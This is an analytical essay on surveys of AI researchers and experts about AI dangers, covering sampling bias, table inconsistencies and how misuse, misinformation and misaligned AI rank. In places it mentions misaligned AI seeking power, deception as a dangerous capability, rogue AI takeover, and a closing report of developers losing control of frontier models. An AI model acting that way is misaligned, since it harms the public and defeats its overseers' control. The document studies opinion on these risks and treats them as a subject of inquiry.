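To learn who had not responded, the team looked up public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. The table shows the differences in participation alongside what Grace and colleagues report about each group's opinions.

| Group | Participation | Opinions of those who answered |
|---|---|---|
| People in industry | 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | Median of 5% for an extinction-level outcome, the same as academics |
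| Women | 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | Less extreme expectations of HLMI, both good and bad |
| People with at least 1,000 citations | 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited | 59% gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents |
| People in Asia | 84% as likely to respond as the average person invited | Median of 10% for an extinction-level outcome among those who took their first degree in Asia, compared with 5% for Europe and North America |

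The preprint compares all four groups with the average person invited. This hardly matters, because under either wording the response rate among industry researchers is about 9% or 10%.

Underrepresentation of a group distorts the results only if the group is fairly large and holds different views. Women made up about a tenth of the researchers, so even if their combined share for a scenario differed from men's by 20 points, correcting for their underrepresentation would move the overall figure by less than one point. Because researchers from Asia were underrepresented, the respondents were probably slightly less worried about extinction than the field as a whole.

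AI Impacts concludes that seniority had little effect on opinions. This is true of citations, but less clearly true of years of experience. The proportion who gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 5% chance was 54% among people with five or more years in their field, 51% among those with ten or more, and 48% among those with twenty or more. If experienced researchers were more often too busy to respond, the survey slightly overstates how worried the field is.

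These comparisons concern HLMI and extinction. The team published no breakdown of the scenario ratings by group, so we can't tell whether, for example, industry researchers worry more about deepfakes than academics do. Matching on job and gender also cannot rule out a difference in outlook, since two doctoral students at the same university may look identical in public records even if only one is interested in AI risk.

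### Did worried researchers answer more often?

That difference in outlook is the basis of the best-known criticism of the sample. Scientific American warned that the survey "may have been biased toward an alarmist perspective". Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, suggested a rough size for the effect in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a forum discussion from January 2024. Suppose a share *c* of all the researchers invited are worried, and they are *k* times as likely to answer as the rest. Their share among respondents is then

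*kc* / (*kc* + 1 − *c*)

Roughly 40% of respondents gave extinction or something similar at least a 10% chance. Christiano considered what the share among all AI researchers would be if worried researchers were three times as likely to answer the survey. It would be about 18%, which Christiano rounds to 20%, so nearly one researcher in five would still see a serious danger.

In AI Impacts' reply, Grace agrees that AI safety researchers were probably more eager to take part. A handful of people wrote to check that their safety-minded colleagues had been invited. But Grace argues that there are too few such researchers to matter much. Only 10.3% of respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, which the questionnaire explained as having "a particular interest" in the subject.

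The 10.3% is only limited reassurance, because it leaves out people who chose the next answer down, "a lot", which was for those who had thought enough to have their own views. The two answers together account for 1,113 people, about 40% of respondents, and some of them may well have taken part because they cared about the subject.

Grace's other argument is stronger. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the matter, having at most heard it come up in conversation a few times, also gave a median probability of 5% for an extinction-level outcome. People who have barely considered a danger are unlikely to spend 15 minutes on a survey because of it. Those who had thought about it a lot gave a median of 9%, so interest does go with higher answers, but the median without them is still 5%.

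This doesn't rule out every form of bias. Among people who had hardly thought about AI's impacts, those who felt uneasy about AI might have been more likely to respond. But the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and it is hard to see how that would have made them three times as likely to respond as the others.

### Two tables that disagree

If interested researchers were overrepresented, they could distort the answers more the further their views are from everyone else's. The appendix to Grace and colleagues' paper has two conflicting tables on this difference, in both the preprint and the peer-reviewed version. The figures below concern the long-run effects of HLMI.

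| | Had thought little (621 people) | Had thought a lot (1,113 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Gave "extremely good" outcomes more than 10% | 68% | 41% |
| Gave "extremely bad" outcomes more than 10% | 34% | 71% |
| Median for "extremely good" | 10% | 15% |
| Median for "extremely bad" | 5% | 5% |

The first two rows come from one table and the last two from the other. If 71% of a group gave more than 10%, the group's median must be above 10%, so it can't be 5%. The figures for good outcomes have the opposite problem, because if only 41% of a group gave more than 10%, the median can't be 15%.

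The second table labels its groups only as "having thought more" and "having thought less", so it might conceivably divide people differently. But the 71% also clashes with the survey's overall result. The 71% amounts to about 790 people and the 34% to about 211, for a total of roughly 1,000. In the whole survey, 38% of the 2,704 respondents, or about 1,030, gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 10% chance. That leaves about 30 of the remaining 970 people, or 3%, who had presumably thought about the subject a moderate amount. A rate that low in the middle group makes no sense if the groups on either side are at 34% and 71%.

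The most likely explanation is that somebody swapped the two figures for people who had thought a lot. If 71% belongs to the good outcomes and 41% to the bad ones, both medians become possible, and the figure for the middle group is about 37%, between 34% and 41%. The row labels would also have to mean "10% or more", since 68% of a group can't have answered above 10% if the group's median is 10%. This is an inference from the published totals, and the anonymized answers could confirm or refute it.

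In the published figures, people who have thought hard about advanced AI seem to be twice as likely to be alarmed as those who haven't. The correction would shrink that gap to seven points. With that smaller gap, even if those who had thought a lot were three times as likely to answer the survey as everyone else, adjusting for this would lower the overall 38% by only about one point. Christiano's worry is that alarmed people were more likely to answer, whatever their level of interest, and correcting this table can't settle that.

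### What the bias would do to the ranking

But if Christiano's invented figure is right and worried researchers were three times as likely to answer, the concern ratings for the scenarios on misaligned AI would be too high, since AI safety researchers mostly study those dangers. Correcting the bias would move those scenarios further down the list.

A hypothetical example shows how large the effect could be. If 45% of respondents were concerned about badly set goals causing a catastrophe, and people with this concern were three times as likely to answer as the rest, the true share would be 21%. The share concerned about false information would barely change, because nearly everyone was worried about it. If it concerned 90% of those worried about the catastrophe and 83% of the others, the share would fall by less than two points.

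The participation bias critics describe therefore can't explain why misaligned AI ranked low. Bias could explain it only if unworried researchers were more likely to answer than worried ones. If the true share of worried researchers were 71%, the figure for economic inequality, unworried researchers would have to be three times as likely to answer to produce the same 45%, and there is no sign of anything like that.

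Self-selection may have lowered concern about the biased AI scenario more than concern about the others. In the 2024 round, AI Impacts asked people who declined the survey why, and 12 replied. Two of them wanted to avoid consequences they expected from such research, including that long-term risks would draw attention away from "systemic problems". Researchers who feel this way probably care more than most about discrimination in hiring. The shortage of women among respondents could have had a similar effect, if women worry more about gender discrimination. But twelve replies are very few, and any effect from the shortage of women would be small.

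The order of the scenarios is generally more trustworthy than the percentages. If the survey attracted people who worry about everything, they would have raised all eleven shares, and the seven-point lead of false information over the manipulation of public opinion could be real even if both figures were too high.

### How well AI researchers forecast

Even a perfectly representative sample of AI researchers could be wrong about AI. Grace and colleagues describe their respondents as experts in AI research who may lack skill at forecasting, and they acknowledge that changes in wording that shouldn't matter had a large effect on the answers. For example, a change in wording doubled the estimated time until high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) from 17 to 34 years.

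About 200 respondents, or about 7% of those asked for dates, also gave an event a lower chance of happening by a later deadline, for instance 50% within ten years and 30% within twenty. That is impossible, because anything that happens within ten years also happens within twenty. The team removed those answers.

The forecasts also changed abruptly. The year by which HLMI had an even chance of arriving moved only from 2061 to 2060 between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then to 2047 in the 2023 survey. Respondents had good reason to change their forecasts after ChatGPT and GPT-4, but the size of the change suggests that respondents in 2022 hadn't expected such progress.

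Averaging many poor guesses can produce a good one, as when a crowd estimates the number of beans in a jar. This works when some guesses are too high and others too low, so the errors cancel out. AI researchers go to the same conferences and read the same papers, so they may well make the same mistakes.

People with strong forecasting records gave much lower estimates of the danger than AI experts did. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Ezra Karger and others in which both groups estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The median was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among 88 "superforecasters", people who had done unusually well at predicting events. It isn't obvious which group was right, since skill at predicting elections a year ahead may not carry over to predicting the effects of a new technology eighty years ahead.

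### The effect of a different answer format

Another result from Karger's study raises doubts about the numbers themselves. The team asked college graduates about the risk of extinction from AI in two ways. According to AI Impacts, one version gave examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". Estimates in that version were lower by a factor of nearly a million. A reduction of that size would turn 5% into about one in 20 million.

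If AI researchers behave in the same way, their 5% might mean little more than "unlikely". Grace gives several reasons to doubt this:

- Someone whose real estimate is 0.0001% and who feels obliged to type a whole number would choose 0 or 1, so it is hard to see how they would arrive at 5.
- Many respondents gave 10% or 50%, and those answers would need explaining too.
- As far as Grace knows, only one study has found the effect, and it isn't clear that the lower answers are the better ones.
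- People who had thought a lot about advanced AI, and who had probably met other small probabilities along the way, gave slightly higher answers than the rest.

The point about whole numbers is persuasive for people who already have a tiny probability in mind, but perhaps the graduates had no number in mind until the question suggested a scale. The lightning example could then have lowered their answers just as percentages had raised them, and neither version would reveal a settled belief. The last reason is weaker because, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge, worry may be what led those people to think about the subject.

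The scenario ratings largely avoid this problem because respondents chose words instead of numbers. But four of the five highest-ranked dangers depend heavily on what voters, governments and companies will do, and AI researchers have no special knowledge of that. Their 86% for false information is almost the same as the 85% of Americans who told the pollster YouGov in 2023 that they were concerned about deepfakes, so on that subject the survey may have measured what well-informed people thought in general. Technical training should help more in judging whether an AI system could end up with the wrong goals.

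### Ratings that rest on expected capabilities

Some of the scenario ratings also depend on what respondents expected AI to be able to do, which their forecasts for particular tasks help indicate. About 250 respondents estimated when AI could solve one of a list of long-unsolved mathematical problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, "without more input from humans". (The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous questions, each with a $1 million reward.) Grace and colleagues report that the combined forecast reached a 50% chance after 27 years, in 2050, later than for any of the other 38 tasks.

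AI improved quickly at mathematics after the survey closed. Grace and colleagues note in the published version that in April 2024 the AI Index, a report that tracks progress in the field, rated AI below people in competition-level mathematics. Three months later, DeepMind's AlphaProof system won a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The result shows how fast a judgment of what AI can do may go out of date, although Olympiad problems are far easier than those mathematicians have failed to solve for decades.

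However, 15 of the 18 tasks that also appeared in the 2016 survey had later predicted dates in 2023, which suggests that the 2016 respondents had expected progress too early on most of them.

If the 2023 respondents underestimated how fast AI would progress, they probably underrated misaligned AI and full automation the most, and engineered viruses to some extent. Those ratings, unlike the rating of deepfakes, depended on how capable respondents expected AI to be by 2053.

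It is harder to judge how much respondents would have underrated misaligned AI. Skill at mathematics is evidence that a system is capable, but it is little evidence of whether the system would try to gain power, the trait respondents doubted most. Someone who rated the scenarios low because of that doubt would have little reason to change the rating when AI turned out better at mathematics than expected.

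## How other surveys order the same dangers

The best check on the 2023 ranking would be to ask a similar group of researchers the same question a year later. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024 but does not appear to have published any scenario ratings from it, more than a year after saying the results were coming soon. Other organizations have since asked AI researchers, risk specialists, security professionals and the public about many of the same dangers.

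In most results from other surveys, misuse again ranks first, with misaligned AI some way below it. The main exception is a 2025 panel that thought misaligned AI was somewhat more likely than false information to cause a catastrophe.

### One worry in researchers' own words

O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed researchers between June 20 and July 22, 2024, about eight months after AI Impacts closed its 2023 survey. They invited a random sample of 99,516 from the 165,226 people who had posted AI papers to the preprint site arXiv since 2020, and offered no payment. They received 4,260 usable responses, or 4.3% of the invitations. The published response rate of 7.6% includes everyone who started the survey. This group is broader than AI Impacts' because it includes scientists from other fields who use AI and social scientists who study it.

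The team asked an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted 3,718 answers into about fifty categories, with up to three per answer. The most common were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). "Misuse" here means incorrect or inappropriate use, which may involve no ill intent.

Alignment and control tied for ninth place with 4.0%, and existential risk came sixteenth with 3.4%. O'Donovan and colleagues round the second figure to 3% and present it as a corrective to the attention that long-term dangers receive.

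But the low figure depends partly on how finely the team divided the answers. One person wrote about rogue AI taking over, and another about making high-stakes decisions with AI that might not be aligned with our interests. The team put these answers in different categories, although both people might have been worried by the same scenarios in the 2023 survey. Together the two categories reach at most 7.4%, which would put them fourth, just ahead of jobs. Adding the categories for advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and human disempowerment raises the maximum to 12.0%.

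Adding up the categories of misuse in the usual sense (malicious use, misinformation, manipulation and fraud) in the same way gives 22.2%. Both totals are upper limits, because a single answer could count in several categories. The overlap may be small, though, because the shares for malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use add up to 26.8%, only slightly more than the nearly 25% of answers that mentioned at least one of them. So deliberate harm probably still leads by a wide margin after the categories on each side are merged.

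The survey also offers some evidence on why misaligned AI ranks low. About half of the respondents (51%) agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable. The team didn't define the term, but it usually means AI that is about as capable as humans at most things. Of those who thought it inevitable, 5% worried about existential risk and alignment, compared with 1% of the other respondents. This fits the idea that doubts about future capabilities reduce concern about misaligned AI. However, 5% is still very low, so those doubts can't be the whole explanation.

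Respondents also chose from a list of harms taken from a 2023 Office for National Statistics survey of the British public. Disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime were the top three for both researchers and the public. Researchers ranked reduced social contact fourth, while the public ranked worse customer service fourth. In the AI Impacts survey, which included more dramatic dangers, reduced social contact had ranked eighth by the share of respondents who were extremely concerned about it.

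O'Donovan and colleagues criticize AI Impacts for treating researchers as forecasters, which they think hides the uncertainty and variety of opinion in the field. This criticism is reasonable for the extinction question but applies less to the eleven scenarios, where respondents gave a level of concern instead of a forecast. The two surveys largely agree on those scenarios.

### A panel of risk specialists

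The most detailed comparison comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which a team at MIT and the University of Queensland published in June 2026. It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions in several rounds and can change their answers between rounds after seeing the group's anonymous answers and reasons. The rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. Of the 272 experts from 37 countries who took part, 214 completed all three.

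Unlike AI Impacts' respondents, these experts needed at least two years in a relevant role or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk to qualify. 99% had worked on AI risk for two years or more. Almost half (125) claimed expertise in misaligned AI, compared with 71 for false information. If misaligned AI ranked low in 2023 because respondents were unfamiliar with the idea, this panel should have ranked it much higher.

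For each of 24 risks, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm by late 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this first on the assumption that governments and companies take no additional measures against AI risks. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains how the team turned each set of answers into one score:

mean severity = 1 × P(negligible) + 2 × P(minor) + 3 × P(substantial) + 4 × P(severe) + 5 × P(catastrophic)

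In a separate question, the experts chose up to three risks that most concerned them over the same five years. The table shows the five risks with the highest mean severity, followed by misaligned AI.

| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe | Share choosing it as a top-three concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 21.6% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 21.6% or less |
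| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 26.8% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 23.5% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 21.6% or less |
| Misaligned AI | 3.44 or less | About 17% | 21.6% or less |

"Competitive dynamics" refers to a race between AI developers or states that leads them to release unsafe systems. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception and weapons design, whether the harm comes from malicious people, misaligned AI or a malfunction, so its top ranking gives little indication of whether the panel feared misuse or misaligned AI more.

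In MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a catastrophe can be a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or the collapse of democratic norms or privacy across a whole civilization. These harms fall far short of extinction, so the study's percentages can't be compared with the 5% and 10% medians from the 2023 survey.

### Average harm and the worst case

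False information has a higher mean severity than misaligned AI, or at least an equal one, but a lower chance of catastrophe. (The figure of about 17% for misaligned AI is worked out from the panel's second set of answers, which put it at 9% after a fall of eight points.)

The two measures can disagree because the mean counts every step on the scale equally. In an invented example, one risk has a 50% chance of substantial harm and a 50% chance of severe harm, for a mean of 3.5. Another has a 20% chance of catastrophe, 10% of severe harm, 40% of substantial harm, 20% of minor harm and 10% of negligible harm, for a mean of 3.1. On the study's scale, severe harm costs at most $10 billion and a catastrophe at least $100 billion. The second risk therefore has an expected loss of at least $20 billion, compared with about $5 billion at most for the first, despite its lower mean.

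The panel's figures support putting false information first when dangers are ranked by the most likely harm, but putting misaligned AI above it when they are ranked by the worst outcomes.

The difference between 17% and 12.8% is uncertain, however, because the 95% range for false information runs from 8.9% to 18.1%. Experts rated only the risks in their own areas, so different people produced the two figures. Those who specialize in misaligned AI may well be unusually worried about it, as *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges.

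The panel also disagreed a lot about misaligned AI, which has no track record on which to base an estimate. One expert noted that nobody has a unified theory of how goals emerge in AI systems. Another doubted that current AI tools were advanced enough to form their own goals. Many of AI Impacts' respondents similarly doubted that AI would seek power.

In their second set of answers, the experts assumed that governments and companies make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Misaligned AI then has a 9% chance of causing catastrophe, lower than inequality and unemployment (11%) or environmental harm (12%). The chances for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks both fall to 12%. AI Impacts' respondents had to decide for themselves how much society would do about each danger, and a respondent who expected society to do a lot could have given misaligned AI a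 low rating for this reason alone.

### Severity compared with top concerns

Three risks are in the top five both for mean severity and for top concerns: weapons and cyberattacks, power centralization, and dangerous capabilities. Competitive dynamics and false information are in the top five for severity, but disinformation and influence (22.1%) and loss of consensus reality (21.6%) replace them among the experts' top concerns. The biggest published difference between the two rankings is for overreliance on AI, which came eighth among top concerns but twentieth by severity.

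The research team suggests that experts may find risks outside their own field more striking, or that they care about harms the severity scale captures poorly. Overreliance fits the second explanation quite well, because emotional dependence on a chatbot can affect millions of people without causing the deaths or financial losses that the scale measures most clearly.

The order of the top concerns is also rather uncertain. The team says all 272 experts saw the question, but the 21.6% reported for each of the two risks tied for fourth place can't be a share of 272 people, because 58 people would be 21.3% and 59 would be 21.7%. The only group size from 200 to 272 that produces all the published percentages is 213, which is close to the number who finished the third round. If 213 people answered, 57 chose weapons and cyberattacks and 46 chose each of the tied risks. Each share has a margin of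 error of nearly six points, so the eleven-person lead could easily be due to chance.

The panel's leading danger was weapons, while AI Impacts' was false information. This may not reflect a difference in concerns, because the Delphi study divides false information much more finely. Its "false information" category covers only falsehoods that AI spreads inadvertently. Deliberate campaigns come under "disinformation and influence", personalized falsehoods that destroy a shared sense of reality under "loss of consensus reality", and impersonation for money under "fraud and scams". A panelist worried about deepfakes could have chosen any of these categories.

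Up to 43.7% of the panel chose disinformation or loss of consensus reality, if nobody chose both. The combined share would be no higher than the 26.8% for weapons only if nearly four-fifths of the people who chose loss of consensus reality also chose disinformation, which seems unlikely with 24 risks to pick from. But weapons and dangerous capabilities also overlap, and merging them would give up to 48.4%. The panel's answers therefore don't show whether it was more worried about false information or weapons.

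The share that chose misaligned AI is less certain. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* gives it as 18%, but it also puts fraud and scams first with 27%, where the study has weapons and cyberattacks, and lists false information where the study has loss of consensus reality. The 18% could therefore also belong to another risk. If it is correct, misaligned AI was chosen more often than the average risk, which would get 12.5% if everyone picked three risks out of 24. In either case, misaligned AI came no higher than joint fourth, on a panel where nearly half the members claimed expertise in it.

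### Security professionals and the public

People who work on national security also put misuse first. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, surveyed them between April 30 and July 15, 2026. According to IST's *AI and the Future of National Security*, 72% placed misuse by adversaries among the top three AI threats to US national security, and automated disinformation came second. The survey's subject probably contributed to this, since their job is to defend a country against its adversaries, and economic inequality or biased hiring would have seemed less relevant.

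In 2023 polls, Americans were also more concerned about deepfakes than about job losses. The gap was 35 points in YouGov's polling, and 17 points if YouGov's deepfake figure is compared with the higher Harvard CAPS/Harris figure for mass unemployment.

Human control appears far more important to the public in a more recent poll by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about eight in ten US adults consider it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many want the government to protect the country's workforce. The poll also found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast.

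But respondents were judging goals for the government, and people can support a goal without worrying that it won't be met. Most would presumably also want the government to keep nuclear weapons under human control, even if they think it already does. "Human control" could also mean control by elected officials rather than technology companies. The poll therefore shows strong support for control of AI, but not that Americans now worry more about misaligned AI than about deepfakes.

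### Surveys that do not rank the dangers

Some other surveys help explain the ranking, although they don't rank the dangers themselves. In Field's survey, for example, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least 20% agreed with both statements. A researcher who holds both views could take misaligned AI seriously and still rate it below dangers that seem less exaggerated.

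Field's results also show how much the choice of experts matters. Respondents rated whether catastrophic risks are overstated on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Academics averaged 3.27, people in industry 3.57, and safety researchers 1.57. A survey of mostly safety researchers would almost certainly produce a different ranking, even if it used AI Impacts' exact wording.

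O'Donovan and colleagues also describe a 2025 Pew Research Center report that compared the views of the public with those of 1,013 AI experts. The experts were more optimistic about AI, but both groups wanted more regulation. That agreement reveals little about which dangers they had in mind, because regulation could be a response to almost any of the eleven scenarios.

The same is true of a November 2026 result reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). More than half of the AI researchers surveyed favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. This is a view about policy and doesn't rank the dangers. Researchers might want a slowdown for different reasons, such as to gain time for work on misaligned AI or to give workers time to adapt.

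### Why the surveys do not form a trend

The leading answer was false information in 2023, malicious use in 2024, weapons and cyberattacks in 2025, and misuse by adversaries in 2026. Because the people and the task changed each time, this sequence is weak evidence that experts have moved from worrying about false information to worrying about attacks.

| Survey | Answers collected | Who answered | What they did |
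|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | October 2023 | Authors at six AI venues | Rated their concern about each of eleven scenarios |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | Authors of AI papers on a preprint site | Wrote down their greatest worry |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | September–November 2025 | Specialists in AI risk | Chose up to three of 24 risks |
| IST | April–July 2026 | National security professionals | Ranked threats to US national security |

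The surveys' percentages are even less comparable than their rankings. Respondents to the second survey each named a single worry, which gives every danger a low share. That alone could explain why false information got 86% in the first survey and misinformation got 8.8% in the second.

The surveys also cover different periods. AI Impacts asked about the thirty years to 2053, the Delphi team asked about the five years to late 2030, and O'Donovan and colleagues set no period. A researcher who expects misaligned AI to become dangerous around 2040 could rate it an extreme concern in the AI Impacts survey and leave it out of the top three in the Delphi survey. The shorter period should therefore have lowered misaligned AI's rank on the Delphi panel's list, although the panel's expertise should have had the opposite effect. The published results can't separate the two effects.

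Opinion may have changed since these surveys. The national security survey's lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, says in IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* that recent cybersecurity incidents in which developers lost control of frontier models all happened after the survey closed, and is sure they would have influenced the results. The incidents also came after the other three surveys in the table, so none of the four rankings reflects them. AI Impacts' 2024 ratings would also be too early.
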